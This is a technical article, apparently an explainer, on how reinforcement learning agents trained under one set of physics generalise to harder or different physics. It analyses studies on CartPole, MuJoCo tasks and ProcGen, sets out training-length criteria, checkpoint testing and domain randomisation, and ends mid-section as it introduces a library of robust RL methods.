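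PPO had 2,048 simulators running in parallel, while SAC and TD-MPC2 each had one. The study presents this as a comparison of commonly used configurations, and versions of SAC that use many simulators might change the result. The time plots emphasise the best of the six runs and show the others faintly, while the step plots show the average. A reader who compares only the main curves is therefore changing both the measure of training length and the statistic. Showing the best run favours an algorithm whose results vary widely. These learning curves also don't establish whether the ranking would change in the same way in a harder regime.

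### When an agent has trained enough

The simplest criterion is a score threshold, such as CartPole's official 475. However, an agent can pass by luck if the experimenter keeps checking. Suppose the rule is ten successes in a row, and an agent's true success rate has settled at 80%. The agent has only an 11% chance of succeeding in all of any given ten episodes, but on average it will pass after about 42 episodes. Testing the policy again on fresh episodes would expose a lucky pass.

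A threshold that suits one task may not suit another. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) measures how quickly agents learn. In a grid world where the best route takes 40 steps, an agent passes when its median episode is at most 10% longer than that. Loosening the limit to 1.5 or 2 times the best length didn't change the conclusions. A windy grid world needed the 1.5 limit because its test scores were noisier. For MountainCar, neither limit worked well, so the main measure was the share of runs that finished in under 200 steps.

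An experimenter can make the same check on a generalisation result by repeating the comparison with nominal thresholds of, for example, 400, 450 and 475. If the method that performs better in the harder regime changes with the threshold, the result depends on an arbitrary choice.

Thresholds also exclude agents that never learn. In Yang's LunarLander tests, the discrete-action version of SAC never landed successfully, so a threshold would leave it without a generalisation score. If another method passes with only three seeds out of ten, an average over those three covers only its most successful runs, so the share of runs that pass should be reported with the average.

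Another criterion is a plateau in the learning curve. It requires no target score, but it can be hard to identify. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) notes that performance in reinforcement learning can oscillate as the agent explores and its policy changes, so a stable sign of convergence may never appear. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, that a plateau can be temporary, and they call determining convergence an open problem. Of the 66 papers they reviewed, 28 did not demonstrate convergence and 19 did so only partly.

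McFadden and colleagues trained PPO agents on a simulated network-defence task, using four groups of settings and 20 agents for each group. After 2.5 million steps, the training curves for two groups had roughly levelled off, while the other two were still rising. Comparing the groups at that point would mean comparing finished agents with unfinished ones, even though they all used the same algorithm.

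A flat curve may also come from an agent that is stuck, or from a learning rate that has decayed to zero. In CartPole, it may reflect the 500-step cap. A policy can keep scoring 500 at nominal gravity for a million training steps while its responses change and its return at doubled gravity rises or falls.

The experimenter can instead match agents on nominal return by choosing one checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) from each agent so that the scores are equal. A difference in the harder regime then can't come from a difference in average nominal score. But the checkpoints may come from very different stages of training. To match agent C's return of 150 at 100,000 steps, the experimenter would need a copy of agent A from much earlier, when it was only partly trained. The experimenter would then learn little about the version of A that anyone would use.

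Policies with equal average scores can also behave differently. One CartPole policy might always last 250 steps, while another lasts 490 in half its episodes and 10 in the rest. At the 500-step ceiling, the rule doesn't determine which checkpoint to use, because many may have the same score but different returns at doubled gravity. The chosen checkpoints also need a fresh evaluation, because noise may have produced the matching scores.

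### What longer training does to the harder regime

All of these criteria refer to the nominal regime, and the return under harder physics may not settle at the same time. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO for 30 million steps on the default physics of four tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. They then tested the policies in 100 other settings, which scaled body mass and either gravity or floor friction by factors between 0.1 and 3, so some settings were easier than the default in at least one respect.

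Return on the default physics rose and then held steady. In the test settings, it improved early in training, then stalled or became unstable at a lower level. Usaratniwart and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the training environment. A stall alone is weak evidence of overfitting, since some test settings may be harder for any policy. The clearest sign would be a test return that falls as training continues.

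Another of their results suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the whole loss. On the inverted pendulum task, which resembles CartPole, agents trained on 26 different settings averaged a return of 907 in the same test, while those trained only on the default setting averaged 527. The default agents therefore fell at least 380 points short of an attainable return. They trained for 30 million steps and the others for 50 million, but the default agents' nominal return had stopped improving noticeably by 30 million.

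Usaratniwart and colleagues also used the plateau to justify an unequal comparison. Their method, GERS, starts from the policy trained for 30 million steps and searches for changes to the reward that raise its return in 25 validation settings. A full search has 100 rounds and trains 60 candidates per round for 81,920 steps each, adding about 490 million steps. The baseline's training stopped at 30 million steps because its nominal return had levelled off.

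That argument addresses the extra training but not the extra selection. In each round, GERS keeps the candidate with the best validation return. Ordinary PPO might also have improved if the experimenters had trained 60 copies per round with the original reward and kept the best. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose the experiment as future work.

GERS scored higher than the baseline on all four tasks, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On two tasks, every GERS run beat every baseline run, which gave a p-value of 0.0079, above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. With five runs per method, this test cannot produce a smaller p-value, so no result could have been significant after correction.

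In the same search, Usaratniwart and colleagues found that candidates were typically only partly trained after 81,920 steps, which made their ranking unreliable. They identify this as a primary reason the search didn't converge. They were reluctant to train each candidate for much longer because it might then overfit to the default physics, but they did not report testing this.

*Bad Habits* (2023) suggests that further training could do harm because an agent that keeps following the same trajectories can learn to rely on correlations that hold only along them. This problem arises on unfamiliar trajectories in the same environment, and *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes it from a change in the dynamics. Both could still affect the same agent. Once a CartPole policy keeps the pole within 2 degrees of vertical, it gets little new experience of larger leans, which stronger gravity may cause.

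Keshari's longer runs show that a growing gap can accompany better, worse or unchanged performance in the test. ProcGen varies the levels of a game, not its physics. The table gives average returns with sampled actions:

| Game | Steps | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 8 million | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 |
| StarPilot | 25 million | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.11 |
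| FruitBot | 8 million | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 |
| FruitBot | 25 million | 26.88 | 20.96 | 5.92 |
| Heist | 8 million | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| Heist | 25 million | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

In StarPilot, the gap between training and held-out scores grew from about zero to 2.11 with longer training, but the held-out score also rose by over 50%. Judging agents by the gap would therefore favour the worse ones. In FruitBot, the held-out score fell while the training score rose, which is what overfitting would produce. The held-out score also fell when the agents took greedy actions. In Heist, only the training score clearly improved.

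Training length may not have caused these changes, because the longer runs also used 16 times as many parallel games and far fewer rounds of updates. Keshari therefore treats the results as a comparison of two configurations. A cleaner test would compare policies saved at 8 million and 25 million steps of the same run.

### Testing several checkpoints

Saving policies along the way lets one set of runs support both kinds of comparison. The experimenter freezes a copy of each agent at several points and tests every copy in both regimes, with the same starting states and the same rule for choosing actions. With more checkpoints, the three invented agents might look like this, with the nominal return before each slash and the hard-regime return after it:

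| Training steps | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 480 / 250 | 300 / 200 | 150 / 110 |
| 400,000 | 500 / 270 | 500 / 150 | 330 / 250 |
| 1 million | 500 / 275 | 500 / 130 | 500 / 380 |
| 3 million | 500 / 270 | 500 / 120 | 500 / 390 |

Each row is a fixed-budget comparison. A sufficient-training comparison instead uses the first checkpoint at which each agent meets the criterion. The earlier comparison left open whether A would catch up with C if it trained for longer, and the table shows that it doesn't. B's return at doubled gravity falls after its nominal return has reached 500, which a single test at the end would miss.

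Logging the episodes, gradient updates and hours at each checkpoint lets readers compare the agents by any of these measures. The tests need little computation compared with training. Running four checkpoints in two regimes for 100 episodes each takes at most 400,000 CartPole steps per agent, with no learning, while training takes 3 million steps.

The experimenter needs to decide in advance whether to choose the checkpoint for the headline result by its nominal returns or by its returns in separate validation regimes. Picking the checkpoint that does best at doubled gravity would break the zero-shot rule. If the hard-regime returns are still changing at the last checkpoint, the experimenter needs to continue the runs to find out where those returns settle.

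## How agents trained on one setting fail

An agent can train until its nominal return stops rising and still fail when the physics changes. Packer and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this in 2018, using the same protocol for six simulated tasks: CartPole, MountainCar (drive a car up a hill), Acrobot (swing a two-link arm above a bar), Pendulum (hold a single link upright), HalfCheetah (run on two legs) and Hopper (hop on one).

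Each task came in three versions. The default version keeps the simulator's usual constants. The random version redraws them at every reset from a range around the defaults, and the extreme version draws them from intervals on either side of that range. For CartPole, Packer and colleagues used these values:

| Constant | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push force | 10 | 5 to 15 | 1 to 5, or 15 to 20 |
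| Half-length of the pole | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.25, or 0.75 to 1.0 |
| Mass of the pole | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.05, or 0.5 to 1.0 |

Packer and colleagues trained agents in each of the three versions and tested them in all three, giving nine combinations. Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes and then ran 1,000 test episodes. Its score was the percentage of test episodes that reached a fixed goal, such as balancing the pole for 195 steps or walking 20 metres. They repeated the procedure five times, and chose settings such as the learning rate using only success in the training version.

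### What the extrapolation score contains

The three published scores cover five of the nine combinations. "Default" is the success rate for training and testing on the default version, and "interpolation" is the success rate for training and testing on the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three success rates: default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme. The table gives percentages for agents with simple feed-forward networks.

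| Agent and task | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, average of six tasks | 78.22 | 70.57 | 48.37 |
| A2C, average of six tasks | 78.14 | 76.63 | 63.72 |
| A2C, CartPole | 100.00 | 100.00 | 93.63 |
| PPO, CartPole | 100.00 | 100.00 | 86.20 |
| PPO, MountainCar | 99.96 | 84.12 | 90.21 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 96.62 | 95.02 | 38.51 |
| PPO, Hopper | 85.54 | 39.68 | 10.36 |

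The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three rates, and only two of them, default to random and default to extreme, come from agents trained on one setting. Packer and colleagues did not publish these two rates separately, but the score gives a minimum for each. If the score is $G$, as a fraction, no rate can be below $G^3$, because the other two are at most 1. For CartPole, each rate is therefore at least 82% for A2C and 64% for PPO.

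A2C policies trained only on the default CartPole passed at least 82% of the extreme tests. Packer and colleagues had chosen the ranges of the physical constants so that a PPO policy trained on the default would fail completely when every constant was at its limit. But the tests drew the constants at random, so they seldom came near such extreme combinations.

Hopper's extrapolation score of 10.36 means at least one of the three rates was very low, but that could be the rate for agents trained on the random version. Those agents already failed 60% of the time within their own training range. The evidence about single-setting agents is the paper's statement that their performance usually dropped a lot in the random version and further in the extreme one.

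Physics further from the training setting can be easier. In MountainCar, PPO's extrapolation score was higher than its interpolation score. Packer and colleagues suspected that easy settings, such as a light car with a strong engine, dominate the extreme version. They mapped the rewards of an A2C policy trained on the default setting across the extreme version and the less extreme one. The policy scored higher in the extreme regions, mostly where the push was strong. In Pendulum, a similar map showed that the policy did worse in the extreme version.

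### EPOpt and RL²

Packer and colleagues also tested two methods designed for generalisation. EPOpt with PPO beat plain PPO on all three average scores, at 85.40, 85.15 and 59.26. But plain PPO never learned the default Pendulum task with this network, while EPOpt with PPO learned it perfectly. Leaving Pendulum out changes the comparison:

| Average of the other five tasks | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
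|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 93.9 | 78.3 | 58.0 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 82.5 | 86.7 | 60.2 |

Most of the lead in extrapolation came from a task that one method hadn't learned. Without that task, the lead falls from 10.9 points to 2.1. The lead in interpolation is more solid but comes largely from Hopper, where EPOpt raised the score from 39.68 to 80.78.

RL² trained on pairs of episodes with the same physics, and only the second episode of each pair counted in its test. This gave it an episode of practice in every test regime, which a zero-shot test doesn't allow. RL² with A2C still averaged only 45.79, 46.32 and 33.54. It did well on Pendulum, with an extrapolation score of 81.79, but plain A2C scored 90.27.

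When Packer and colleagues removed the practice episode by training RL² on single episodes, its average scores with A2C rose to 66.83, 65.19 and 55.76. When they used five episodes per group instead of two, the scores fell to 41.08, 41.11 and 27.97. The difficulty of training on longer sequences seems to have outweighed the benefit of extra practice.

### The same task in another physics engine

A change of simulator also changes the physics, even when the task has the same name. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, trained agents on three versions of CartPole. One used OpenAI Gym's own equations, and the others used the physics engines ODE and Bullet. For each algorithm and version, they trained 100 agents with different seeds and ran each agent 100 times in every version. The maximum return was 200.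 These are PPO's average returns:

| Trained in | Tested in Gym | Tested in ODE | Tested in Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 193.2 | 75.6 | 18.1 |
| ODE | 118.0 | 195.0 | 22.5 |
| Bullet | 25.5 | 13.3 | 194.8 |

The diagonal gives the scores of agents tested in the version they trained in, a reference that most such tests lack. PPO learned each version almost perfectly, so the versions were about equally hard for agents trained in them, and nearly all of the loss off the diagonal comes from transfer. A policy trained in Gym scored about 119 points below the ODE-trained agents in ODE and 177 below the Bullet-trained agents in Bullet.

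DQN appeared to transfer better from ODE to Gym, scoring 112.3 in ODE and 117.4 in Gym. But many DQN agents had not learned the task, so their scores had less room to drop. Transfer also varied widely between agents that differed only in their random seeds. The Gym-trained DQN agents averaged 66.9 in ODE, yet about ten of the hundred reached roughly 200.

The three versions probably differ in more than their engines. In Gym's CartPole, no policy can drop the pole in fewer than 8 steps, even if it starts from the worst state and always pushes the same way. DQN agents trained in Bullet averaged 5.95 in ODE, so the ODE version must also differ in something like the push force, the time step, the scoring or the limits that end an episode. A frozen policy would also fail if two versions listed the observations in a different order, even if the physics were nearly the same. The experiment shows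 that a policy can fail completely where the task is no harder, but not which difference caused the failure.

Policies transferred much better in one direction than the other on a related task, the inverted pendulum, in which the agent applies a continuous force to the cart. SAC policies trained in the MuJoCo physics engine averaged 130.2 out of 200 when tested in Bullet, while those trained in Bullet averaged 2.4 in MuJoCo.

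### Frozen tests after training on a sequence

A more recent experiment kept the same CartPole equations and changed only the constants. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*, Vicco Zarate and Vicco (2026) trained agents on Mars, Jupiter and then Earth, for 2.5 million steps in each regime. They then froze the agents and tested them in these regimes and two new ones, Neptune and Brown-dwarf. The pole's mass was 0.05 on Mars, 0.5 on Jupiter and 0.1 in the other three regimes.

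The time constant and the angle a push can hold follow from CartPole's formulas, assuming the code updated the stored masses. The last four columns show average returns, from 50 runs for the learned policies and a separate set of 30 for the random policy.

| Regime | Gravity | Half-length | Time constant (steps) | Angle a push can hold | Random | DQN | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
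| Mars | 3.7 | 0.1 | 9.3 | 69° | 9.0 | 401.6 | 488.0 | 495.7 |
| Jupiter | 24.8 | 1.5 | 12.3 | 15° | 33.7 | 75.2 | 21.6 | 52.1 |
| Earth | 9.8 | 0.5 | 12.6 | 43° | 22.2 | 442.0 | 498.0 | 500.0 |
| Neptune (new) | 11.15 | 0.5 | 11.8 | 39° | 21.8 | 443.7 | 497.9 | 500.0 |
| Brown-dwarf (new) | 50 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 10° | 16.3 | 238.2 | 379.5 | 393.5 |

Only the Neptune and Brown-dwarf results are zero-shot. The drop on Jupiter is forgetting, meaning later training overwrote something the agent had learned. PPO averaged 498 on Jupiter at the end of its Jupiter phase and 21.6 after its Earth phase.

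PPO and SAC lost almost none of their Earth return on Neptune, where gravity is 14% stronger than on Earth, and kept over three-quarters of it on Brown-dwarf, where gravity is five times Earth's. These agents had trained at a gravity of 24.8 as well as at Earth's, so an agent trained only on Earth might do worse. Vicco Zarate and Vicco trained no reference agent on Brown-dwarf, so it is unclear how much of the loss there a better policy could avoid.

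The paper's own method, the Evolutionary Neuroplastic Agent, evolves small networks by mutation and selection instead of gradient descent. It stores the successful ones, indexed by the physics in which they worked. During the test, it chooses among them by comparing the pole's motion with learned models and tracking returns. It averaged 461.3 on Jupiter, so storing whole policies largely prevented the forgetting.

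The method scored 381.6 on Brown-dwarf, about the same as PPO and SAC, so remembering old regimes gave no measurable advantage in a new, extreme one. It also learns from the returns of earlier test episodes, which breaks the one-episode rule. In a separate comparison, Vicco Zarate and Vicco limited it to a single stored network throughout the test, and its average on Brown-dwarf fell from 367.2 to 239.7.

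A similar experiment on HalfCheetah varied gravity, floor friction and wind. Agents trained for a million steps in each setting, first on Earth with a soft head wind, then on a heavy planet with rough ground, and then on a slippery Mars. SAC's average return on the heavy planet fell from 7,544 to 1,301 after the later training, another case of forgetting.

In the two new HalfCheetah regimes, SAC averaged 6,774 on ice and 2,642 in a strong head wind. It did better on ice than on Earth, where it had trained but now scored only 4,353. Ice resembles the slippery floor of its last training phase, so similarity to recent training may have mattered more than whether the agent had ever trained in the regime. The strong-wind regime differs from Earth only in its wind. Returns there were 39% lower than on Earth for the same frozen SAC policies and 58% lower for PPO's, though stronger wind also lowers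 the return that any policy can reach.

### Responses that fit the old dynamics

The Jupiter result isn't zero-shot, but it is useful for studying how agents fail, because a return of 498 was clearly attainable there and the pole falls at almost the same rate as on Earth. The final PPO policy still did worse than random pushing. With no pushes, the pole would stay up for about 24 steps even from the worst start. PPO averaged 21.6, so its pushes were knocking the pole over.

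The pole's length offers an explanation. Suppose that a policy pushes right whenever

$$a x + b\dot x + c\theta + d\dot\theta > 0$$

and left otherwise, where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are positive weights. CartPole's equations give $\tfrac43 l\ddot\theta \approx g\theta - \ddot x$. A push to the right that adds $\Delta$ to the cart's velocity therefore takes $3\Delta/(4l)$ from the pole's angular velocity, and the sum changes by

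$$\Delta\left(b - \frac{3d}{4l}\right)$$

For the policy to work, a push to the right has to lower the sum, so that the pushing eventually stops. This requires

$$\frac{d}{b} > \frac{4l}{3}$$

The threshold for the ratio is 0.13 on Mars, 0.67 on Earth and 2.0 on Jupiter. If training on Earth leaves the ratio between 0.67 and 2.0, the policy works on Earth, but on Jupiter each push to the right makes it favour pushing right more strongly, so it keeps pushing the same way until the pole falls.

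Gravity doesn't appear in this condition, which fits the results. Neptune and Brown-dwarf have the same pole length as Earth, Mars has a shorter pole, and performance collapsed only in the regime with a longer pole. The condition also predicts that a policy trained on Jupiter should suit Earth better than a policy trained on Mars suits Jupiter. PPO typically solved Earth by the first check, 5,000 steps after switching from Jupiter, but needed 47,743 steps to solve Jupiter after switching from Mars. The longest pole in Packer and colleagues' extreme version has a threshold of only 1.33, which may be why policies trained on the default setting still worked there.

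The Jupiter result shows that a frozen policy can respond wrongly in a regime that the same algorithm can master. The pole-length explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because a trained network isn't a simple weighted sum and nobody has measured the ratio in these agents. An experimenter could estimate the ratio by slightly changing the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity when the pole is near upright, and recording how much each change shifts the network's output towards or away from pushing right.

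Timing is a separate way for responses to be wrong. When the pole falls twice as fast, the agent has half as many decisions in which to catch it, and a given lean calls for a different response. CartPole's equations allow a test that separates timing from the strength of the push. Multiply gravity and the push force by four, halve the time step, and halve the velocities before the policy receives them. If the starting velocities are doubled too, the policy faces exactly its nominal task, played at double speed, and must score the same. The experimenter then undoes one adjustment at a time:

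| Setting restored to its usual value | What changes for the policy |
|---|---|
| Time step (0.02 seconds) | The time constant drops from 12.6 control steps to 6.3 |
| Velocity readings | A given stage of the fall comes with velocity readings twice as large |
| Push force (10) | The angle a push can hold drops from 43° to 13° |
| All of them | The ordinary frozen test at a gravity of 39.2 |

If the policy fails when only the time step is restored, it acts too infrequently for the faster fall. If it fails when only the velocity readings are restored, its responses to speed are the wrong size. If it passes with either change alone but fails the ordinary test, the combination causes the failure. None of the studies above ran such a test, so timing remains a plausible cause of the performance drops they report.

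CartPole may be an unusually easy test of generalisation to new gravities, because the policy chooses only the direction of a fixed force. A rule that gets the direction right keeps working over a wide range of gravities, whereas a HalfCheetah policy must also choose how hard to drive each of six joints.

### Actuators at their limit

A policy may also choose sensible actions that are too weak for the new physics. In LunarLander, for example, stronger gravity leaves less thrust for braking, and no action can prevent a crash if the craft nears the ground too fast.

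In CartPole, this limit can't by itself cause a fall from an ordinary start. On Brown-dwarf, the sum of the pole's angle and the product of its angular velocity and the time constant starts at 0.056 at most. While this sum is below 0.18, the pole is recoverable and each push in the right direction makes the sum smaller, so every fall on Brown-dwarf must include some pushes in the wrong direction.

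Under harder physics, fewer wrong pushes are enough to make the pole unrecoverable. From an upright start on Brown-dwarf, it takes about four in a row. On Earth it takes about nine, and by then the pole has passed 12 degrees. A policy that makes occasional mistakes, or that deliberately tips the pole to bring the cart back to the centre, could lose episodes on Brown-dwarf through habits that are harmless on Earth.

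Rewinding a failed episode can show whether the power limit caused the failure. The experimenter restores the simulator to its state 10, 20 or 50 steps before the failure and lets a strong reference controller take over. If the reference controller recovers from a given point, recovery was still possible there and the policy missed it. If it fails from every point back to the start, the episode may have been impossible from the start, though a better controller might still succeed. A high rate of full-power actions is weaker evidence that the limit caused the failure, because a policy can also use full power in the wrong direction.

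The limits follow from the equations, but none of the published results described here shows that they caused a trained agent to fail.

### States that training never reached

With stronger gravity or a weaker push, the pole can lean at large angles that a well-trained policy rarely encountered in training, and the network's output at those angles may be arbitrary. This could explain why Usaratniwart and colleagues saw returns in other regimes stop improving while the nominal return kept rising.

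In Packer and colleagues' videos of HalfCheetah, agents trained on the default physics ran with a fairly flat posture. Those trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and could recover after falling on their faces. In the more extreme settings, they also took shorter, stiffer strides, which were slower but seemed to make them harder to trip. Packer and colleagues hypothesise that the agents developed this gait to counteract difficult settings, but the videos come from only one run of the experiment.

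To test whether a policy fails because it lacks experience of certain states, an experimenter can keep the old physics and change only the starting state. For example, the default pole could start at 8 degrees, moving outwards at 0.3 radians per second. Two pushes in the right direction are enough to stop it. If the policy fails from there, it lacks experience of such states, since the physics hasn't changed. If it recovers easily under the old physics but fails from the same state under the new physics, the changed dynamics are the cause.

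The experimenter can get realistic starting states by recording those the policy reaches under the harder physics, then starting the policy from them at the default setting. Using only states from just before a fall would be unfair, because some of them may be impossible to recover from in either regime.

Unfamiliar states are a plausible cause of failure, but Packer and colleagues' videos don't isolate this cause from the others, because agents trained on varied physics had practised in unusual states and under unusual dynamics at the same time.

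### Observation statistics from the old regime

Many agents rescale each observation before it enters the network, by subtracting a running mean $\mu$ and dividing by a running standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat o = \frac{o - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The statistics used to rescale observations are part of the policy. When both they and the network stay frozen, the same raw observation always produces the same action, so keeping statistics from the old gravity does not necessarily harm the policy at a new one. Replacing them with new statistics would change the policy, and could make it worse even in a regime it used to handle.

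Vicco Zarate and Vicco designed their agent so that each stored network keeps the statistics it had when it was stored. The statistics of networks still in training keep drifting, so the program adjusts the first layer of these networks to keep their behaviour the same.

Rescaling inputs with statistics from training can still do harm when the values fall far outside the training range. Suppose the pole's angle had a standard deviation of 0.01 radians in training, and the code limits every rescaled value to between −10 and 10. The network then receives the same value for all leans beyond 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in the same direction, even though the episode continues to 12 degrees. Without this limit, very large inputs can have a similar effect by pushing the network's units to the flat ends of their response curves.

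The experimenter can first count how often the cap takes effect. If it never does, it can't be the cause. If it often does, the experimenter can raise it and run the same episodes again. A higher cap changes what the policy does at those extremes, so an improvement would point to the lost information as the cause. A lack of improvement wouldn't rule that out, because the network may never have learned to use the information.

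A bug in the evaluation code can cause a similar failure if the code doesn't load the saved statistics or keeps updating them during the test. The first error also lowers the return in the nominal regime, so rerunning the policy there with the same code reveals it. Comparing the statistics before and after the test reveals the second.

Caps and saturated units are a plausible cause of failure in physics tests, but the evidence here doesn't isolate their effect. Performance fell when Vicco Zarate and Vicco switched off the detection of new physics. Switching it off removed the resets of the statistics, but it also reduced the number of stored networks and removed their labels.

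### Hidden physics and the epistemic POMDP

Even a perfectly trained policy with no mechanical limits can also fail, because one observation may call for different actions under different physics, and the agent can't see which physics it is in. Ghosh and colleagues generalised this argument in 2021 in their work on what they call the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty from a lack of knowledge.

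The argument starts from what training leaves undetermined. After the agent has seen training data $D$, several contexts $c$ may still be possible at test time. Let $p(c \mid D)$ be the probability of each one given the data. The best policy is then the one with the highest expected return across these possibilities:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_c p(c \mid D)\,R(\pi, c)$$

where $R(\pi,c)$ is the policy's expected return in context $c$. Now imagine a different problem, in which the simulator draws $c$ with the same probabilities at the start of each episode, keeps it fixed and never reveals it. A policy's expected return in that problem is given by exactly the same formula. Generalising to an unknown context is therefore equivalent to acting in a partially observed problem, even if every individual context is fully observed.

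This equivalence matters because fully and partially observed problems can require different kinds of policy. A fully observed Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that needs no memory or randomness. In a partially observed one, the best policy may need to remember earlier events in the episode, and the best policy without memory may need to choose actions at random. Standard training aims for a policy that is optimal in the training contexts, which can be arbitrarily bad in the partially observed problem.

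In an invented example, a craft has a stuck valve that opens if the agent turns it the correct way. A wrong turn does nothing. A constant the agent can't see determines the correct direction, which is left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. The episode ends when the valve opens or after 100 steps.

| Policy | Expected number of steps |
|---|---|
| Always turn left | 30.7 |
| Turn left or right with equal probability | 2.0 |
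| Turn left 60% of the time, the best choice without memory | 1.9 |
| Turn left first, then right if that fails | 1.3 |

The first policy makes the most probable choice at every step, but in 30% of episodes it repeats a useless action until time runs out, so it does far worse than random turning. Keshari's greedy ProcGen policies scored below random play in Miner and may have failed in a similar way. Ghosh and colleagues used a guessing game with images and ProcGen levels for their own demonstrations, neither of which varies physics.

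Applying the argument to an agent trained on a single setting requires an extra assumption. If the agent trains only at a gravity of 9.8 and $p(c \mid D)$ reflects only the training data, nearly all of the probability is on 9.8, and the nominal policy is the right choice. The uncertainty comes from the experimenter, who knows that the test will use other values. Nominal training then optimises the wrong objective, but identifying a better policy requires specifying a range of likely test physics.

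Hiding the physics from an agent does little harm if one fixed policy does well in every context, as Benad and colleagues expect for continuous changes of mass or gravity. Packer and colleagues' results show that such a policy exists for a sizeable range of CartPole physics. When trained on the random version, feed-forward A2C agents, which have no memory and no access to the physical constants, succeeded in 100% of test episodes across its whole range. Hidden physics therefore can't explain why a default-trained policy fails within that range, at least by the 195-step standard.

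The Hopper results are less clear. PPO without memory reached only 39.68% when it trained and tested on the random version, while EPOpt reached 80.78% with the same kind of network. Most of PPO's shortfall therefore came from something other than hidden physics, though some could have arisen because different bodies and floors need different actions for the same observation.

To test whether two regimes conflict, an experimenter can train a reference agent in each and give both agents the same observations. Where the agents choose different actions, the experimenter forces each action in each regime, lets that regime's reference agent finish the episode, and compares the returns. The regimes conflict at that observation only if each action earns a clearly higher return than the other in one of the two regimes. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because when the pole is near upright, a CartPole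 agent can often push either way and correct itself on the next step.

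## What varied training and information about the physics change

Training at a single gravity does not reward an agent for learning behaviour that works at others. An experimenter can vary the physical constants during training, give the policy their values as input, or give it a memory from which to infer them. Any of these may raise a frozen policy's return in a harder regime. They can also change what the test measures, because an agent trained at doubled gravity is not extrapolating when it is tested at doubled gravity.

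### Redrawing the constants for every episode

Domain randomisation alters one step of training. Each time the simulator resets, it draws new constants from ranges that the experimenter has chosen and keeps them until the episode ends. The agent doesn't observe them. The learning algorithm stays the same, but it now searches for the policy with the best average return over the whole range:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_{\text{train}}}\left[R(\pi,c)\right]$$

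where $p_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of the training constants. A policy without memory must find one set of responses that works acceptably everywhere, even if those responses are not the best for any particular gravity.

Suppose a nominal CartPole agent trains only at a gravity of 9.8 m/s², and a randomised agent trains at gravities from 4.9 to 19.6. At 19.6, only the nominal agent extrapolates. If the randomised agent does better there, that matters to anyone who needs a pole balanced at that gravity, but it shows little more than that training at a gravity improves performance at that gravity. At 29.4 both agents extrapolate, but the randomised agent's training range ends much closer to the test value. Testing the randomised agent at 39.2, twice the top of its range, would correspond to testing the nominal agent at 19.6, twice its training gravity.

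### How much variation to use

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, which compares PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, also varies the width of the training range. The experimenters trained agents on 18 simulated control tasks at five levels of randomisation, scaling body mass, joint damping, actuator strength, friction and link length. They then tested the frozen policies in two regimes. The near-default test used the same ranges as the narrow training level. The shifted test drew each constant from bands just outside those ranges. For example, body mass was 0.70 to 0.85 or 1.15 to 1.30 times the default.

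| Training level | Body mass (multiple of default) | Near-default test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 | Extrapolation, except at the default | Extrapolation |
| Narrow | 0.85 to 1.15 | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| Moderate | 0.80 to 1.20 | Interpolation | Partly extrapolation |
| Broad | 0.70 to 1.30 | Interpolation | Interpolation |
| Extensive | 0.50 to 1.80 | Interpolation | Interpolation |

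All 15 fixed settings in the shifted test most likely took moderately randomised agents outside their training range on at least one constant, so "partly" understates the extrapolation at the moderate level. If the test draws all five constants independently and uniformly, only about 1.2% of its settings have every constant inside the moderate ranges.

All three algorithms could benefit from randomisation, and none benefited consistently more than the others. Wider training ranges did not steadily increase the gains. In the near-default test, narrow randomisation often beat nominal training, but widening the ranges could reduce the gain. In the shifted test, broad and extensive training did not consistently beat narrow or moderate training, although their ranges covered every test setting. On the finger-spin task, where a simulated finger must keep a hinged body spinning, narrow randomisation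 did well in the shifted test even though every test setting lay outside its training ranges.

The study's explanation is that wide ranges make the task harder to learn and spread the agent's experience thinly. If the five constants are drawn independently, all five fall within the narrow ranges in about one episode in 37 at the broad level and about one in 600 at the extensive level. An agent can therefore see very few episodes that resemble the test regime, even when its training distribution includes that regime.

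The transfer results use only the best run from each set of training seeds, which favours levels whose results vary widely between seeds. Wider ranges may also need longer training, so a decline could come from unfinished learning, a poor compromise between regimes, or both.

### Robust methods as the shifts grow

Chen and colleagues compared a much larger set of methods. Their RobustRLlib library, released in October 2026, contains 17 algorithms designed for robustness and 6 standard ones, which they evaluated over 273 perturbation settings. Some of the robust methods randomise the physics, some train against an adversary that pushes the body or corrupts the observations, and some learn cautiously from a fixed dataset.

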